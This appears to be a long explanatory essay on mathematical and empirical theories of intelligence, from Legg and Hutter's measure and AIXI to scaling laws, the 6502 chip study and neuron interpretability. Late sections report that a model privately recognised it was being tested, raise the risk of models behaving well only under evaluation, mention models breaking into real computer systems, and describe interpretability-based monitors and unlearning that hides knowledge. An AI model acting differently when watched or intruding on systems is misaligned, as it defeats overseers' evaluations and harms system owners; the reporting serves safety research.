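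There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give each one a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. Their reason is that intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The full measure is:

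intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected total reward

Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest descriptions of 2 bits and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 0.2 + 0.003, or about 0.203. An agent that earns 0.1 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second scores 0.025 + 0.031, or about 0.056. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, to score very low, since it played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

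The measure also ranks simple learners sensibly. In another example, an agent at a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. Planning ahead helps in many environments, so it raises an agent's score.

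This is pure reasoning, since Legg and Hutter made no new measurements of people, animals or machines. Their formula puts great weight on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of ordinary text, which is very little for describing even a kitchen.

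### The ideal agent

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he named AIXI. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen so far.
2. It gives each one a probability, which is higher for environments with short descriptions and for those that fit its experience well.
3. It works through every possible sequence of future actions and responses.
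4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can build AIXI. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, it would have to determine which shorter programs eventually give the right output and which run for ever. Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. Even if someone supplied all the probabilities, the planning would take far too much computation. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, the next 100 steps could go in about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ ways.

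Some admirers of AIXI conclude that the theory of intelligence is simple and that the hard part is fitting it into a finite computer. Critics answer that intelligence largely consists of coping with limited computing power, because a machine without limits could solve almost any problem by trying every possible solution. Legg and Hutter deny that efficiency is part of the definition. They argue that nobody would call a rat more intelligent than a person just because it learned and solved problems equally well with a smaller brain. They are right about how people use the word, but AIXI doesn't help anyone who wants to know how a real brain achieves so much with limited computing power.

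AIXI also has trouble with other agents like itself, whereas people deal with other people all the time. It considers only environments that a program can describe, at least approximately, and AIXI is too powerful to be part of such an environment. So, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, if two AIXIs met, neither would consider the true situation as a possibility.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, nevertheless describe universal AI as "theoretically well understood". Legg and Hutter co-wrote this Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop. The team takes its endpoint for progress from AIXI, but the numbers in its forecasts come from measured trends. Each year the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computers 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which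 the team rounds down to tenfold growth a year in effective computing power.

### An arbitrary choice of language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but this matters little if the task is only to predict what comes next. Any general-purpose language can run a translator for any other, so if the translator takes 500 bits, switching languages adds at most 500 bits to the shortest program. A predictor that favours short programs will therefore make only a limited number of extra mistakes, however long it runs.

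For agents that act, the choice can matter much more. Suppose that in a second language the first environment in the toy example takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 2. The ranking of the two agents reverses:

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score in original language | Score in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.203 | 0.050 |
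| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that this could happen, but they expected the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that it could be enormous. They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a language that gives a very short description to one particular environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but if the agent ever breaks the rule, it never receives a reward again.

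Suppose the language gives this environment ten times as much weight as all the others together. AIXI then assigns a probability of only 1/11 to breaking the rule being safe, so it can't expect more than 1/11 of the maximum reward from breaking it. It will follow the rule as long as it expects more reward than that from following it. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that obeys the rule gets the same observations as it would in a normal environment.

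AIXI can therefore score close to the lowest possible intelligence if it uses an unlucky language and is measured in a different one. When predicting a string of ones and zeros, it might be right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. In some languages, an agent that does nothing gets a nearly perfect score. Another argument for AIXI's optimality was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent. They concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory" of intelligence.

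These languages are contrived, and an ordinary one would probably give sensible results, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define an ordinary language. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard language, but someone still has to choose the standard. The natural way to choose is to ask what kind of world the agent will live in, which we can only learn from experience. Mathematical work showed exactly where the definition needs outside knowledge but couldn't supply that knowledge.

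### Proofs that it can't be done

Other researchers have tried to prove that some approaches to intelligence cannot work. Most of these proofs concern intractability. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size 60, a method with *n*³ steps takes 216,000 steps, while one with 2^*n* steps takes more than a billion billion.

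In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagined an engineer who can collect flawless examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method. The engineer has to produce a program of limited size that is at least slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might in new situations. The team proved that no tractable method can always do this unless a large family of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable is in fact tractable. They concluded that the AI systems people build in the near future will be "decoys" rather than human-like minds, and that researchers should instead use AI as a tool for developing theories of cognition.

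The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof is about the wrong data. The team's informal argument concerns human behaviour, but their proof allows any pattern of situations and responses that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns as hard to predict as a good secret code. It isn't surprising that no method can learn all of them, and this doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is also thought to be intractable in general, yet mathematicians have done it for a set of 85,900 points.

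Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof. Anyone who tried would have to define "human-like" exactly and consider what a particular learning method assumes before it sees any data. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning will lead to human-like AI, but his objection succeeds against the theorem as a claim about people. The engineer's program only has to do slightly better than chance, and language models seem to do much better than that in written conversation.

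The proof also depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Even if these refutations are right, the problems could still be intractable, because the time needed to solve them could grow faster than any fixed power of the input size but slower than an exponential.

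An earlier result is more awkward for the instruments-first view. In 2021 Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to the work of cognitive scientists. They described an idealised version of that work, in which scientists observe behaviour and infer a theory that could account for it. They studied versions of this task at different levels of explanation and proved that each was either intractable or impossible for any computer to solve.

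This seems bad for anyone who hopes to work out the mind by thinking about behaviour, but it is no better for anyone who plans to collect more data, because the difficulty lies in getting from the data to a theory. Brain recordings do rule out many theories that behaviour alone allows, as supporters of the instruments-first view can point out. But someone still has to find a theory that fits the recordings, and nobody has shown that this is easier. Guerzhoy's type of objection also applies here, because the proof covers every possible pattern of behaviour, and the human pattern may be one of the easier ones to explain.

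In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue on different grounds that human-level general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no achievable model can capture, living in open-ended surroundings where past averages may be no guide to the future. They reject the reply that a large enough neural network can approximate almost any mathematical function. That reply is weak because the theorems behind it, like McCulloch and Pitts's proof, show only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. But a machine doesn't need a complete model of people or the weather to act intelligently, since people act intelligently without one.

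Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss AI's rising test scores, partly because the questions may have appeared in the training data. This is a reasonable worry about tests with published answers, but having seen the answers can't explain AI's proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

### Training needs only calculus

The mathematics used to train neural networks is much simpler than any of this. It is mainly the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course. If one quantity affects a second and the second affects a third, multiplying the two rates of change gives the rate at which the first affects the third.

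Take a network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by the weight to produce its output. The input is 2, the correct output is 6 and the weight starts at 1. The output is therefore 2, and the error, output minus correct answer, is −4. Training tries to reduce the square of the error. The square changes at a rate of 2 × error as the output changes, and the output changes at a rate equal to the input as the weight changes. The chain rule gives:

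slope = 2 × error × input = 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 1 to 2.6, and the output from 2 to 5.2. The next slope is −3.2, which raises the weight to 2.92. After one more step it is 2.984, close to the correct value of 3.

If the signal passes through a second weight on its way to the output, the slope for the first weight is also multiplied by the value of the second. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output and reuses these products, so it can find the slopes for billions of weights at once. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (Scellier, 2020) describes adjusting weights by their slopes as the main method of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

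Engineers have made many refinements to neural networks, mostly by trial and error, so building intelligent machines has not required heavy mathematics. It might be needed to explain why a trained network can handle examples that weren't in its training data, because knowing how each weight changes isn't enough.

### Prediction and hindsight

Theorists can describe almost any result after the event. Predicting one is more impressive, and deep learning theory has a mixed record at this.

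One of mathematics' clearest successes is in choosing the learning rate. The best value usually depends on a network's width, meaning how many units each layer has, and trying many values on a very large model would be far too expensive. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the settings with width so that training stays stable and keeps changing the network's internal features. With this scaling, a good learning rate for a small network should also suit a large one. In 2022 they and their colleagues chose settings on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a similar model, and the search for settings took only 7% as much computation as the training. However, the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why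 the method works so well at practical sizes.

In another case, experiment came first. In the one-weight example, a learning rate of 0.25 makes the weight jump between 1 and 5 for ever, and any higher rate makes the errors grow. In general, the limit on the learning rate is 2 divided by the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The curvature in this example is 8. Mathematicians had long known about this limit, but in 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that as real networks train, their greatest curvature often rises until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, then stays there without the training breaking down.

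Theorists later explained why the curvature stops rising. When the weights begin to swing back and forth, the swings push the network towards regions with less curvature. Nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

Scaling laws also started as observations. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law, as the model, its training data or the computing power grows. If the error is proportional to data^(−0.1), for example, ten times as much data cuts it by about a fifth, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about a fifth. These laws became central to planning large training runs, but researchers got the exponents by fitting curves to results.

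Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated exponents from the text itself. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation has four steps:

1. The further apart two tokens are, the weaker the statistical link between them. At a distance of *n* tokens, its strength is proportional to *n*^(−β).
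2. A limited sample of text also contains links that are there by chance. In *P* tokens of text, their strength is proportional to *P*^(−1/2).
3. A model can learn only the links that are stronger than chance, so the distance over which it can use context grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).
4. With *n* tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could remove is proportional to *n*^(−γ). Putting in the distance from step 3 shows that the avoidable error falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

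For a collection of simple children's stories, the team measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the avoidable error by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles the exponent was 0.141, which predicts a cut of about 28%. Within the margins of error, these predictions agreed with the learning curves of trained networks over most of the range tested.

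This is an advance because the team didn't adjust the formula to fit the learning curves. They needed trained models to estimate γ, but models of quite different designs gave similar values. They also assumed that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within its reach, and their tests supported this. They tested small networks over distances of only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and nobody has checked the theory at that length. The theory's inputs come from measuring language rather than brains.

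Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is a more ambitious attempt to explain what networks learn. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can do the same thing. If a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and the right answer is always zero, the network is right whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other one is. A solution with more freedom of this kind is in effect simpler. Watanabe measured this with a number, λ. In ordinary statistical models λ is half the number of weights, which would be 1 here, but for this network it is only ½.

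With *n* training examples, the theory favours the type of solution with the lowest value of:

*n* × average error + λ × ln *n*

Suppose a crude solution has an average error of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while an accurate one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 10. The crude solution is more probable until there are about 7,100 examples, after which the accurate one is more probable. This might explain why networks sometimes gain an ability suddenly. But the theorem describes an ideal learner that weighs all possible settings by their probability, whereas real training adjusts one set of settings step by step to reduce the error. Researchers have estimated λ during the training of small language models and found that it changes in stages, which roughly match changes in what the models can do. So far, this research has mostly described the stages rather than predicted them.

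### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

In *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (2024), the physicist Haiping Huang listed basic questions that had no satisfactory answers, such as why neural networks with far more weights than training examples don't memorise the examples. He thought a unified theory of how networks and brains compute might be impossible, but still recommended looking for a theory by studying simplified models, as physicists do.

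The computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that the memorising puzzle is less mysterious than people think. He pointed out that other kinds of model behave the same way, and that older mathematics can explain this behaviour. A model can safely be very flexible if it has a mild preference for simple solutions that fit the data.

Simon and colleagues go further and argue that a general theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already forming. It would predict broad quantities such as a network's overall error rather than follow every weight, much as physicists describe a gas without tracking each molecule. Part of their evidence is that simplified networks sometimes have exact solutions. In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for networks whose layers only multiply and add. These networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and a pattern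 twice as strong takes about half as long to learn. A network learning about living things might separate plants from animals before it separates birds from fish. More realistic networks also tend to learn simple distinctions first.

Sceptics object that theorists have been trying for decades without success, and that the systems they understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon's team replies that theorists have only recently had such powerful networks to study, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop. The team accepts that a theory of large language models is a long way off and hopes to explain the building blocks first. It also admits that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

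The optimists have a reasonable case that some theory is forming, because their predictions about learning rates and scaling go beyond what anyone had fitted. But a theory that predicts a model's average error may not explain how it writes a poem or why it lies. Simon and colleagues compare their project to the physics of an organism and expect others to supply the biology and psychology. They also compare it to thermodynamics, which grew out of attempts to understand steam engines that already worked. That history fits the building-first view better than the four-step argument.

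### When proofs become cheap

In 2026 AI systems became able to do some of the hardest mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time under an outside force, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. If the only obstacle to a theory of intelligence were proving difficult theorems, researchers should now be able to develop one quickly.

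One response is that choosing the right definitions is now harder than finding proofs. The problems that AI solved had exact statements that mathematicians had agreed on years before, whereas nobody has written down a statement whose proof would explain intelligence. A computer can check that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement captures what people wanted to know.

Attempts to explain intelligence with mathematics have mostly run into trouble over definitions. Leike and Hutter's argument about AIXI takes less than a page of algebra, and the difficulty it exposed was the choice of language. Guerzhoy found a gap between "any pattern of behaviour" and "human behaviour" in van Rooij's argument, but no error in the algebra. Simon's team lists ten open problems, and at least three require a definition: what counts as a feature inside a network, what makes one function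 simpler than another, and when two networks have learned the same thing.

The case against this view is that mathematicians often find good definitions by trying to prove things. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler noticed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces always seemed to equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, because it has a hole. Such exceptions led mathematicians to define more carefully which solids the rule covers, and eventually to develop a theory of holes. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, researchers can try many definitions of a feature, see what follows from each and discard those with absurd consequences. AI systems may also eventually propose good definitions themselves.

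Theorists also face obstacles other than definitions. They can write down exactly how a large network learns, but they can't solve the equations, and better mathematics would help directly with that. In other cases they lack a measurement, as Cagnetta's team would have if nobody had counted how often words occur together.

Even so, the view about definitions seems mostly right for the goal of stating general principles. When proofs are easy to produce, it is easier to reject a bad definition of intelligence, because the proofs reveal consequences that nobody would accept. They help less with recognising a good one, since a definition can have reasonable consequences and still leave out most of what people mean by intelligence. Someone has to compare the definition with real minds and machines to notice what is missing.

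## What is learned when every part can be measured?

If missing data were the only obstacle to explaining brains, a system that people can measure completely should be easy to explain. Nobody can measure a brain completely, but researchers have tested this idea on an old computer chip and on artificial neural networks. In a network, they can read and change every weight and every activation (the number a unit outputs at a given moment).

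### From a broken radio to a games console

The idea of testing biologists' methods on a machine came from a 2002 essay by Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist who studied cell death. Lazebnik asked whether biologists could fix a broken radio with the methods they use on cells. He imagined them buying many identical radios, sorting the parts by shape and colour, and removing parts or shooting the radios with metal particles to see what went wrong. They would find a wire whose removal stops the music, and give it an important-sounding name. But a radio can fail because a part is badly tuned, which doesn't change how the part looks or what it connects to. Lazebnik thought engineers can fix radios because they share an exact language for describing circuits, and he wanted biologists to develop one too so that they could reason better about cells.

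The neuroscientist Konrad Kording had a related worry. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011), he expected molecular biology to improve experiments on brains so much that the hard part would be interpreting the data rather than getting it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this. Jonas and Kording thought a radio was too simple to stand in for a brain, so they chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

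A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out the connections between all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The group's simulation of the chip is accurate enough to run the original games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. One instruction might tell the chip to add the contents of two registers, small stores that each hold one byte. The arithmetic unit does this with adders for single binary digits. Each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal this description. They recorded the chip as it started up Donkey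 Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

### What neuroscience found in the chip

They began with the wiring. Another team had used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region of the chip into types by their connections. One type stored digits in time with the chip's clock, two mostly turned ones into zeros and zeros into ones, and another controlled the movement of data between three registers and a shared data line. These groups are real, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the sorting doesn't show that the chip fetches instructions and carries them out.

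Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 each mattered to only one or two games. None of these transistors is specialised for a particular game such as Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who found a neuron that affected only one behaviour might conclude that it was specialised for that behaviour. If only one game happens to do a certain kind of sum while it starts up, breaking a part of the circuit for that sum will stop only that game.

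Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with something in the outside world. They counted each switch from off to on as a pulse and compared each transistor's pulse rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They displayed five of these, and knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

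Several results looked like published findings about brains. Pairs of transistors were hardly correlated, but larger groups were active together far more often than chance would explain. The average activity of each region had its own rhythms, which in a brain might suggest how regions communicate but in the chip are a by-product of the computation. The researchers also looked for influence between regions in a standard way, by testing whether past activity in one helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results, but in Pitfall it did not detect the influence in the other direction.

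The last method, dimensionality reduction, used all the transistors at once. If 1,000 transistors always switch together, one number at each moment describes them all. The method looks for a few such patterns that, added together in different amounts, approximate the full recording. Jonas and Kording extracted six patterns from the Space Invaders recording and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

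This was the most successful of the analyses. It found the clock, which is as basic to a computer as a heartbeat is to an animal, but it didn't come close to explaining how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording gave three reasons. They had recorded only the start-up of three games, so the data missed much of what the chip can do. The method adds patterns together, while transistors combine signals in more complicated ways. It also ignores the hierarchy of transistors, gates, adders and larger units, which engineering students learn first.

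### Was the chip a fair test?

Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, told The Economist in 2017 that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be, because it runs its instructions one at a time while a brain does many things at once. He also pointed out neuroscientists have made real progress, for example in explaining how the visual system picks out lines and shapes.

Jonas and Kording agreed that brains and processors differ greatly, and warned against generalising too freely from one to the other. But they argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to explain, because it has one type of part where a brain has hundreds, it behaves the same way every time, and researchers can do any experiment on it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects the methods to work on brains merely because brains are different. It doesn't address Varoquaux's second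 point. Tuning curves failed on the chip, but they led to the discovery of direction cells in rats.

Another reply is that Jonas and Kording chose bad experiments, because even starting a video game uses much of the chip at once. If they had made the chip repeat a single sum, disabling transistors might have revealed the adder. They accepted this, but answered that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to find a task that uses only one function of a brain. They added that someone looking specifically for the adder might find it, but only with a good understanding of how computers represent numbers in binary.

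People with that understanding have explained parts of the chip from the same reconstruction. In 2013 the engineer Ken Shirriff traced the circuit that detects when a sum is too large. The 6502 can treat a byte as a number from −128 to 127, so 100 + 50 comes out as −106, and the chip sets a flag to mark the mistake. Shirriff already knew what the flag was for when he followed the wires to it from the carried digits through a handful of gates.

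An engineer who knew what sort of mechanism to look for could therefore work out the chip from the complete data, but general-purpose statistics were not enough. This weakens the claim that better measurements alone will produce a theory, but not the more modest claim that measurements are necessary, since nobody could have simulated the chip or traced its circuits without the wiring map.

### Why single neurons looked hopeless

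In one respect artificial neural networks are a better test than the chip, because nobody designed their weights and there is no manual to check an explanation against. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each unit does, but not why the network behaves as it does.

Interpretability researchers call the units neurons, and they began by trying to find out what makes each one active, with discouraging results. In a network that recognises images, one neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure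 used.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. A small case shows how this can work. Two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept corresponds to one of these pairs of activations:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair and adds the results. If only a cat is present, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. If a cat and a car are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87). The checks then give 0.5 for "cat", 0.5 for "car" and −1 for "tree", which still identifies the right concepts. The activations cancel out and the information disappears only when all three are present. The scheme works well if concepts rarely occur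 together, but neither neuron means anything by itself. Thousands of neurons allow vastly more combinations that hardly interfere with one another.

If networks worked like this, researchers would have to separate the combinations before they could study anything. They therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. They hoped each item would stand for one concept.

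### Turning activations into sentences

A more recent method skips the list of concepts and translates activations directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two helper models, which both start as copies of the language model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads some text, and the researchers copy its activations at one point in the network. These form a long list of numbers.
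2. The first helper turns the numbers into a description in ordinary words.
3. The second helper receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. A program measures how far the new numbers are from the originals, and reinforcement learning adjusts both helpers to make the difference smaller.

The second helper can succeed only if the description carries information about the activations. Given only "a sentence about animals", it could not tell dogs from whales, so training favours more specific descriptions. After training, people can read the first helper's descriptions and ignore the second helper.

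Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions showed that the model had identified its situation as a test, although it didn't mention this in anything it wrote. This matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. The team confirmed its findings with other methods.

The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards the helpers for recovering the numbers, not for truth or clarity, so a description could include false details that don't harm the reconstruction. The first helper is also a capable language model, and might supply a plausible story that the activations don't support, much as the digital sphinx's decoder supplied the walking. The descriptions therefore need independent checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to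 misbehave. AI agents that investigated it did better with the descriptions than with the alternative tools, sometimes even without access to the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

Even an accurate description covers only the information present at one point in the network. It doesn't explain how the model detected that it was being tested, or what it would have done if it hadn't detected this.

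### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers in the field had misread their evidence, and he withdrew conclusions he had helped to establish. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share. Another famous example had seemed to show an image network storing information about cars among neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

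His best evidence comes from retraining the same image network with later improvements in design, but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but after retraining 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular types of car. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron because they lack space, since the small versions should then have been the hardest to interpret.

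Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to have several jobs started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might be unable to explain it. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He warned that these figures are only a rough guide, because they depend on how much weak activity one includes and what one considers a single job.

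Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron became active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John".

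Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's contributions with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. They also switched neurons off, and usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

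This helps explain what went wrong with the chip. Tuning curves show what a part's activity correlates with, but they can mislead researchers about what the part contributes. Researchers relied on the same kind of evidence when studying network neurons, which seems to be partly why those neurons looked worse than they are.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a third study, tested whether people could use descriptions of neurons to make predictions. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model and described each one in words. From a description alone, a separate model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to boats, for example, a rough description would be enough, because few random passages are about boats. In a harder test, the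 researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Research with older methods had already suggested the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as compactly with its own neurons as with the lists that sparse autoencoders produce. Together, these studies make a strong case that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers thought in 2023.

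### Readable parts and an unexplained whole

It is less clear that anyone can now explain a network as a whole. Tigges and colleagues found that, in one model, they could set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero while raising prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that an explanation could leave out most neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining how the largest model chooses one word would therefore have far more neurons to account for, even if each had a simple label.

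The neurons are also only part of a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to squeeze extra concepts into the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. She argues that superposition among the neurons would create too much interference, while the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Even if the neurons are free of superposition, the information passing between them could therefore be hard to interpret.

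*Media Monitor* cites two harsher critics of Cammarata. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Potts's complaint has weakened since the November studies, but Hilton's is consistent with all of them. The label "boats" describes what one neuron does, but it doesn't explain how thousands of neurons together write a program or prove a theorem, just as a list of gates doesn't explain how a chip carries out instructions.

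In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of plans (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year it had turned towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

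The change doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible, because urgency was also a motive. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Anthropic also needed to investigate why its models had broken into real computer systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. Two of the best-equipped teams in the field, with access to every number in their models, had decided that full explanation was not the best use of their time.

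The narrower work has produced discoveries that would have been hard to reach by reasoning alone. Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A tester who only asked the model questions might count that as success. They also found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

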